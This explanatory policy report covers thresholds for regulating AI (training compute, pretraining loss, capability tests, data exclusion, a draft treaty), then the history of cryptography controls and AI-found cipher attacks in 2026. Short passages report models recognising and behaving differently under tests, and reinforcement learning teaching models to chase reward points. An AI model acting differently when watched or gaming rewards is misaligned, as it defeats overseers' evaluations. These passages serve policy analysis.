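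Most of these rules require developers to test and report, but don't forbid them to build or release anything. The export rule went further by requiring a licence, but it exempted published weights, so a developer could have avoided the requirement by making the model's weights public.

The European threshold is more flexible than the American ones. A company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose the risks the law covers, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model that does pose them. California's law instead requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

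### How a compute threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold gets weaker as researchers find ways to train models with less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, with 44 times fewer training operations, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

More recent progress on language models looks faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score for each model. They then modelled the score as

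ability = k × log(compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the training methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, since Meta had trained each family with a single recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

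The table shows what this does to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (low end of the range) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6× (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50× (high end of the range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

At the central estimate of a sixfold efficiency gain per year, the training compute needed for a given ability falls from the American threshold of 10^26 operations to the European one of 10^25 in about 15 months. But the range around that estimate is very wide, and all three model families came from one company. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply a gain of about 20 times a year, which Ho and colleagues find suspicious and can't explain. The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large models. The sixfold figure is enough to show that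 a threshold needs regular revision, but it is too uncertain to write into law as an automatic yearly cut.

Anthropic reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) adds that these totals include the later stages of training, and calls this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models to have used more.

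Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that since June the company had recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most other companies'. Outsiders had already been overestimating its compute. In March 2025 the business professor Ethan Mollick added a note to one of his posts, quoted in Willison (2025), saying Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

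Whether officials should lower the compute threshold depends on what worries them. To keep covering a particular ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, they would have to cut the threshold about sixfold every year. After four years it would be about 8 × 10^22, which a university group could reach. If they only want to watch the newest and strongest models, they can leave the threshold alone or even raise it, provided those models use much more compute than everyone else's. But Anthropic's figures show that this approach would also miss some models, because some of those that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below the threshold.

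### Limits on a model's prediction error

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure closer to ability (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity, which is the same measurement on another scale, would be 2.

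Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they could monitor AI behaviour better. He expected transformative new abilities to appear when loss on OpenAI's own test text reached roughly 0.68 to 0.7. But he did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

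A regulator who counts only the operations used in training could easily miss progress that shows up in a model's loss. For example, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the non-profit evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

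However, most of today's models go through a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and get rewards for doing well. This can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and discussing the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of ability.

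| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a considerably stronger model.

Per-token scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look better. Measuring the loss per character of a shared text would remove most of this difference.

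A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using, so capabilities could jump if someone stole the methods or the limit ended. They still support the proposal as one measure among several, because even a temporary delay would give safety researchers more time.

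Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

### Capability thresholds

Testing the finished model avoids the problem with loss, because the test reflects everything the developer did in training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI companies, describes how developers do this. They specify in advance a worrying capability, such as helping people carry out a biological attack, and what they will do if a model has it. One kind of test measures how much the model improves novices' success rate on a simulated version of the dangerous task, by comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't.

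For the cipher example, a developer might recruit 200 people with no training in cryptography, give half of them the model, and ask everyone to break practice ciphers. If ten people succeed without the model and 30 succeed with it, the model has tripled the success rate. The developer needs to decide before the trial how large an increase is too much. The trial also has to be large enough, because with ten people in each group, the same rates would mean one success without the model and three with it, which could easily be luck.

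Lawmakers have started to write thresholds of this kind. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill introduced in June 2026, would require reports on an unreleased model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, discusses the bill and calls for similar thresholds to decide when companies should be pushed to slow their riskiest research. The bill's trigger is closer to the actual worry than a count of operations, but two honest companies could easily disagree about what "materially" means.

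A test can miss an ability because the volunteers are bad at using the model, or because the testers do not give it the tools that a determined attacker would. Someone may also find a better way to use the model after its release. Models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which both Pachocki and Kaplan treat as a growing problem. If a model behaves differently during a test, the result can be meaningless even if the researchers designed the trial carefully.

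It is also much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it doesn't. To show that a model is below a threshold, testers need a task hard enough that the model fails, and models are solving hard tasks quickly. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, describes tests that models had largely solved barely a year later. A near-perfect score shows only that the test was too easy. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for research proposals that capability tests were "not on track" for the role policymakers expected them to play.

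Sometimes only a test's developers can interpret its results. The ability scores in Kaplan's comparison come from Anthropic's own version of a public index. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, that version draws on hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and outsiders can't compare its scores directly with the public ones. If a law set a limit of 150 on this index, everyone else would have to rely on Anthropic's calculations. Government tests can be just as opaque, and those under Executive Order 14409 are classified.

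METR's review of Anthropic in November 2026 shows the same difficulty with a threshold written in words. Anthropic had committed to extra precautions if AI brought about a "dramatic acceleration" of its progress. METR researchers examined internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's researchers, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow progress. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check,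 but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

His explanation is reasonable, but it means a company may have good reason to keep secret the evidence a regulator would need to tell whether the company has crossed this threshold.

### Restricting training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from gaining a dangerous ability by leaving material out of its training data. This approach is most developed in biology, where some models learn from DNA much as language models learn from text. They predict the next letter of a genetic sequence, and researchers can then use them to interpret mutations or design new sequences.

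The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 with open weights in 2025, after training it on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, so that the model would perform poorly on them, and they reported that it did. By the formula above, training the 40-billion-parameter version took about 2 × 10^24 operations, far below the general American threshold but about 20 times the biological threshold in the 2023 order, which President Trump had revoked a month before the release.

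The exclusion has been only partly effective. Outside researchers found that further training on viral data could restore some of the missing ability, and anyone can download the model and try this. The safeguard makes misuse harder for someone without biological data or experience in training models, but it can't be relied on to stop a competent group.

Experiments on text have been more encouraging. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of some small language models. These models were much more resistant than models with ordinary safeguards to later attempts to teach them the material. But they could still use such information when a user included it in a request, so the method protects less against someone who already has the right documents.

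Data controls are weaker when the withheld data is easy to find elsewhere, and many viral genomes have been in public databases for years. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to focus controls on new and unusually informative data, such as measurements of how particular genetic changes affect a pathogen's behaviour. They would grade biological data by risk, much as governments grade laboratories. Nearly all of it would stay open, and only approved users could access the most dangerous data, on secure computers.

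These measurements are slow and expensive to produce, so a control could restrict them before they spread. It would also hinder vaccine designers and public-health agencies, who need the same measurements to predict which variants will escape a vaccine. A cheap approval process, like the one that gave academics access to the engineered mice, would limit this harm. Data controls would help less in the cipher example, because the relevant mathematics is already in textbooks.

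### Lists of agents and experiments

Biologists have more experience than AI researchers with rules about techniques. In 2012, during the dispute over the H5N1 papers, the US government introduced a policy for reviewing risky biology research that it funded. The policy covered a project if it used one of 15 listed germs and toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making a germ easier to spread or resistant to treatment.

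A scientist could check both lists before starting work. This is an advantage over pre-publication review, which may begin only after the dangerous result exists. But the list of agents contained no coronaviruses, so the policy did not cover even risky experiments on them. The lists could also cover fairly safe work, such as a project that might make a listed germ slightly more resistant to a drug that nobody used. The scientists would still have to justify that project to a committee.

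In May 2024 the government published a revised policy with a longer list of agents. It also added a category, less dependent on the list, for work expected to make a germ more likely to cause a pandemic. The policy encouraged institutions to review computer models that could help design dangerous organisms, but did not require them to. This was a cautious step given how quickly such models were improving, but no one had a tested way to review them.

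The revised policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a germ more harmful or easier to spread. The order also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they missed the deadline. The order's definition covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have "significant societal consequences". This closed the gap for unlisted germs, but scientists now had to predict how officials would interpret that phrase.

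The revisions have moved from listing named agents towards describing expected results. Such descriptions last longer than lists, which are clear but go out of date, and they give officials more discretion.

### A draft treaty on AI research

The most ambitious proposal to restrict AI techniques comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that combines compute limits with restrictions on research. Under it, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

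| Training run | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, so they set low limits. Some models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Their proposal would let people keep using existing models but ban training new ones on that scale.

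Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. A group with an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the rules, but only very slowly.

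If better methods make AI development six times more efficient each year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that now takes 16 chips four years to produce would take them eight months after one year and about 40 days after two. Scher and colleagues use an older, lower estimate of a threefold gain each year and still conclude that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't think governments should monitor home computers even if they could, so they would restrict the research instead.

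They also fear sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery like it, or a new kind of AI that needed far less compute, could undermine the treaty with little warning.

The treaty would therefore restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. It would still allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers. For training runs between the two limits, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

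American biology policy mostly works by attaching conditions to government funding, while the treaty would bind private companies and individuals everywhere. Violations of the treaty would also be harder to detect, because a biologist has to obtain a listed germ, keep it alive and work in a suitable laboratory, whereas an AI researcher can work out a more efficient algorithm on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues reply that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could keep track of them. That was plausible in 2025, but it becomes less so as AI systems take over more of the research, because a team would then need fewer experts.

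The treaty's proponents acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and defend it only as necessary to prevent something much worse. If they are right about the danger, compute limits without research limits would fail within a few years. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would expect the treaty to block a great deal of useful science and give governments new powers to watch scientists, with little benefit in return.

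### Capability research and safety research

All these restrictions on techniques assume that an official can tell research that makes AI more powerful from research that makes it safer. Some cases are easy to classify. For example, a method that halves the cost of training is capabilities research, while a study of how often chatbots flatter their users is safety research.

Many important techniques are harder to classify. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, largely trying to make AI follow human wishes, showed how to train AI systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. The technique later helped turn language models from erratic text generators into useful assistants, which attracted enormous investment. A committee would have had good reasons either to restrict the technique or to leave it unrestricted. Research on how models work internally is also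 hard to classify, because someone who finds out which parts of a model do nothing useful can remove them and make the model cheaper to run.

Kaplan's figures suggest that the two goals also overlap in finished models. On Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2, its largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan warned that larger models are also better at noticing tests, so they may not be as well behaved as they look. But limiting pretraining alone to slow capabilities could make models less safe because, as Kaplan pointed out, it could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase points or pursue the wrong goals.

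When Anthropic trains a model that pushes the frontier forward, it waits 14 days before using that model in capabilities research, though it exempts work on alignment, security and safety. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which projects are exempt. Any company would be tempted to describe a borderline project as safety work. The same temptation would arise under Fist and colleagues' proposal that companies move resources from their riskiest research into making further automation safer.

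A list could avoid some of these arguments by describing measurable results, as biology policy increasingly does. For example, it might cover any method that cuts the compute needed to reach a given test score by more than a fifth. Inspectors could repeat the measurement without asking what the researchers intended. But the rule would also cover a safety technique that happened to reduce training compute by that much, and researchers often don't know how much compute a method will save until they've tried it on a large model.

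The draft treaty's list of approved methods would be easier to enforce because inspectors would only have to recognise the methods on it, but it would make safety research harder. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 240 billion tokens of text reaches 10^22 operations, and it would be small by today's standards. Anyone who wanted to test a new and safer way of training a larger model would first have to persuade officials that the method did not also make the model more capable.

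## Cryptography: where all three kinds of control have been tried

Governments have tried all three kinds of control on cryptography, the science of ciphers and digital signatures. The US National Security Agency (NSA) was involved in most of these attempts. It has conflicting interests in controlling cryptography because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones.

### Why cryptographers publish attacks

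Almost no cipher can be proved secure, so cryptographers trust one only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. They publish their designs and keep only the keys secret. Anyone who finds a weakness normally publishes that too, so that designers can repair or abandon the cipher before banks and browsers depend on it. Researchers also attack cut-down versions of good ciphers to see how much safety margin the full versions have. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people who use the best AI models to try to break cryptography should be encouraged, because nothing else would make anyone trust it more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

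### The NSA and the universities

Until the 1970s governments did most serious cryptography in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year three researchers at MIT found a practical version, RSA. *Scientific American* described it, and the MIT team offered a technical report to any reader who sent a stamped envelope.

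That July an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' society that published much of this work. He warned that presenting such papers where foreigners could hear them might break the rules on exporting arms. He wrote as a private member, and the agency said it had not prompted the letter. MIT stopped mailing the report for some months while its lawyers considered the matter. Hellman, at Stanford, followed a lawyer's advice and presented two papers himself so that his students would not carry the legal risk. The government did not prosecute anyone.

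In 1978 the US patent office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group in Seattle. Officials lifted both orders within months, after the inventors complained publicly. The National Security Agency also tried to influence which cryptography research the National Science Foundation funded.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then turned to persuasion. At his request the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended voluntary review. An author would send the NSA a copy of a cryptography paper before publication. If the agency saw a danger, it would ask for changes or a delay and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's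 science adviser from names the Council supplied. The committee could only advise, so the author could publish anyway. Davida sat on the study group and dissented because he thought even a voluntary scheme was unjustified.

Some researchers sent in their papers, and the agency seldom objected. The scheme took few resources to run and left authors free, but a researcher who distrusted the NSA could ignore it. In 1989 the agency persuaded Xerox to hold back a paper on fast ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had spoken for in 1977, but someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

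### Export rules in the 1990s

American law classed encryption as a munition. By the early 1990s companies could generally export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which was a control on a technical feature. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work. In 1995 a French researcher used spare time on about 120 computers to break a 40-bit message from the Netscape browser in eight days. Three years later the EFF built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

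Officials made exceptions for some uses. From 1997, an approved bank could get a special certificate that switched a foreign customer's browser from weak encryption to strong. The browser already contained the strong cipher, so the rule worked as a control on applications, enforced by software.

The rules worked badly for publications. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, copies went abroad, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. But it was legal to export a printed book, so his supporters printed PGP's source code, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into a computer.

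The US government moved most encryption from the arms list to the dual-use list in 1996. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after one technical review. Online shopping needed strong encryption, foreign firms were already selling it, and American firms were losing sales. Some judges had also begun to treat source code as protected speech, in *Bernstein v. United States*. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the weak export-grade keys created to comply with the old rule, and that an attacker could trick them into using one.

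### The attacks Anthropic published in July

AI models began doing serious research in cryptography in 2026. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited, and using it cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

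In June, Anthropic told the designers of the cryptographic scheme HAWK about an attack on it, and in July it published the attack with working code. The designers withdrew the scheme, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). No products used HAWK yet, so publication harmed nobody, and it kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which scrambles data in ten rounds. The model made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical, because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. The model found it in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. A reviewer judging its danger before publication would have faced the same wait.

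Anthropic had also shared advance copies with the US government and industry. It ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a working attack on systems already in use.

### The lattice papers

On 16 November Anthropic sent drafts of new work to several outside cryptographers, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. The US government also received drafts. Ten days later *Nature* ran a news story on whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and by the weekend the rumours had centred on RSA.

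One paper's title leaked after Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of it, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and publishing one lets a person prove later that they knew the text, as Hooke did with his anagram. But anyone can hash likely titles until one matches, and someone had recovered this title by the next morning.

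Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST chose because they should resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break RSA and most of the digital signatures now in use. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying lattice problems faster than any earlier method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

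An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the old attack on a key of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps and the new one takes 2^((log n)^3), with the logarithm in base 2. At n = 512 the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one 2^729, so the new one is useless. At n = 16,384 the old attack takes 2^4096 steps and the new one 2^2744, so the new one is faster, but neither would ever finish.

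Researchers who had read the real paper told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, too many to build with all the atoms in the observable universe. More than 20 cryptographers, who had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group that weekend, advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. Anthropic said the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

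### The findings that stayed secret

On 2 December the NSA cited discoveries by AI companies and told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (ciphers designed to resist quantum computers). The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The agencies did not name the discoveries or the ciphers they affected.

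Some news reports assumed that they meant the lattice papers. OpenAI and Anthropic corrected this in a joint statement on 5 December. Each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. These flaws have nothing to do with the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

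The companies and agencies have confirmed that much, but the rest comes from anonymous sources. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused work on possible cryptographic breakthroughs, and the *New York Times* reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google had almost stopped its cryptography research in November. One of its sources said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October.

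Axios published its own account the same day, VandeHei's (2026) *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He confirmed that the administration had asked for a pause but was unsure whether every company had agreed to one. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, HeadTopics' summary of *Financial Times* reporting, says the NSA wanted any such work limited to small teams in close contact with it. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the newspaper that there had been a new and valid discovery.

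### The rules the NSA is considering

The two sources told Reuters that the NSA had shared draft rules with the companies. Under the draft, people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry would need security clearances, the NSA would see significant findings first, and commercial models would be less able to find weaknesses in ciphers. The Block noted that Reuters could not establish whether any of this would become a formal requirement or who would enforce it, and that neither the agency nor the companies immediately responded to its questions.

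| Measure | What it restricts | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their methods | Publication | Confirmed by both companies |
| The NSA sees significant findings first | Publication | Proposal reported by Reuters |
| Companies pause code-breaking research | Research technique | Reported by several outlets; not confirmed by the companies |
| Researchers need security clearances | The people doing the work | Proposal reported by Reuters |
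| Commercial models have limits on code-breaking | Use or capability, depending on the design | Proposal reported by Reuters; OpenAI and Anthropic confirm adding safeguards of their own |

The first look resembles the 1981 scheme, except that it is not voluntary. Under the 1981 scheme, an author could appeal to a committee with an outside majority and then ignore its advice. Nobody has reported an equivalent for the first look.

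Clearances would mainly restrict who may do the research. American clearances normally go only to citizens, so requiring them would exclude many people in this field, and Anthropic's trouble with the June order suggests how disruptive that could be. Clearances would also restrict publication indirectly, since people with access to the most sensitive secrets usually have to submit their later writing for review.

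A company could limit a commercial model's capability by training it to be bad at code-breaking, though this might make it worse at other mathematics. Or it could leave the ability in place and refuse certain requests. OpenAI and Anthropic say their safeguards should stop models from helping to develop new attacks on "widely used" cryptography. Read literally, that would still let a designer test a proposal such as HAWK, and finding a flaw does the most good at that stage. But engineers who maintain widely used ciphers would need an exemption, so the company would again have to check who was asking.

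### Why one set of results came out

In the same week, Anthropic published the lattice attack but withheld the other findings, mostly because they were more dangerous in practice. Nobody can run the lattice attack. The withheld findings apparently bring some current ciphers closer to being breakable by a rich government, although no one with direct knowledge has said so publicly.

A defence exists in both cases, so its existence can't be the deciding factor. People worried about the lattice result can choose larger keys, or hybrids that combine two unrelated systems so that an attacker has to break both. The defence against the withheld findings is to adopt the post-quantum standards. The cases differ in how urgently people need the defence and how long it will take to reach them.

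Replacing a cipher across the internet takes years. Operators first have to find every place they use it. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* summarises the NSA's warning that some devices have the old signatures built into hardware that nobody can update after purchase. An executive order this year moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Britain still gives its large organisations until 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

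Even a quick replacement would not protect messages that spies have already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the cipher, and z the years until an attacker can break it. Some data will be exposed if

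x + y > z,

and the exposed data covers x + y − z years of messages. With x = 10, y = 4 and z = 8, an attacker will eventually read six years' worth while it still matters.

Withholding a method can raise z. If secrecy delays attackers by two years in this example, it protects two years of messages, which is a solid argument for keeping the methods secret. But cutting y by two years protects just as much. Naming the weak ciphers would help attackers know where to look, but it would also tell banks and hospitals what to replace first. If naming them sped up replacement by two years and the attackers by one, it would be the safer choice. The companies have withheld both the methods and the names, though the case for withholding the names is much weaker.

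### Theft and independent discovery

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to crack encryption. That fear is reasonable for a file that describes an attack, and it supports limiting who can read the file, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they have done. It is a weaker reason for a pause, because a spy who stole the model itself could ask it to find the attack again.

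The main objection is that others will make the same discoveries anyway. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from reaching similar results. The two companies cited her with approval in their joint statement. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not.

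History offers some support for both sides. In 1973, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out what became RSA and kept it secret. The MIT team found it independently four years later. IBM's designers discovered a powerful attack on ciphers in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish the method until 1990. Sixteen years would be more than enough time to replace today's ciphers, and even four would help a great deal.

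Neither seems likely now. OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately, in the same few months, though they haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same. The HAWK attack cost about as much as a year of one engineer's time and needed no specialist. Foreign groups don't yet have the unreleased models behind the latest findings, so secrecy probably delays them, perhaps by months. Soghoian is right that secrecy can't last, but a few months still help people who have started replacing their ciphers.

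They are much less useful if the research stops as well. The NSA is telling everyone to move to new ciphers, and the lattice papers are the best public evidence of how well the mathematics behind those ciphers withstands AI. The review group asked the companies to report which systems they had attacked, which had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. A company that has paused its research can't produce that information. If the new standards have a flaw, it would be far better to learn of it in 2027 than after governments have finished installing them.

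### An agency that makes and breaks codes

If the NSA saw research before publication, it would learn of weaknesses before the people who could repair them. The agency has good reason to want some of them fixed, since American banks and soldiers use the same ciphers as everyone else. It also has reason to leave others unrepaired for a while so that it can read foreign messages.

The NSA has both strengthened and weakened cryptographic standards. When IBM was designing DES, the standard American cipher from 1977, the agency helped make it resistant to an attack IBM had discovered. But it also persuaded IBM to accept a 56-bit key, which outsiders criticised from the start as too short. The worst case came to light in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to a back door that the NSA had arranged in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. Anyone who knew the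 hidden relationship between two of the generator's constants could predict its output and so work out people's keys. NIST withdrew it the following year.

Outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell whether the NSA is requesting a delay to protect them or to exploit them. To its credit, the agency did warn the public this time, and sooner than the companies had expected. But a rule also has to work under future directors. A fixed deadline for telling the affected designers would remove much of the temptation, and so would requiring the NSA to share the first look with a body that has no interest in breaking codes.

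### Deciding on the basis of rumours

The immediate complaint from people who run systems that depend on the old ciphers is that they don't know what to do. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency Ethereum, told users of the privacy service Tornado Cash to withdraw their money because BN254, a system the service relied on, was no longer secure. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin says cryptography behind Ethereum's validators is 'no longer comfortably safe'* (2026) describes posts in which Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, explained the reasoning. BN254 already had only about 78 bits of security, and he guessed that the new attacks might reduce this to around 60, which would make it about 260,000 times easier to break.

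Buterin had no access to the findings and disliked having to rely on "whisper networks", though they had been right before. He wanted the companies to disclose the target and severity of the known attacks, so that people could replace what needed replacing without needless panic.

Many people had already panicked about the lattice research. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who saw it before its release, had told the public that it did not threaten Bitcoin or Ethereum. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he later asked why Anthropic had left it to people like him to reassure the public. Another critic, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic should not have kept a harmless result secret for weeks. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, puts more of the blame on commentators who did not wait for the disclosure.

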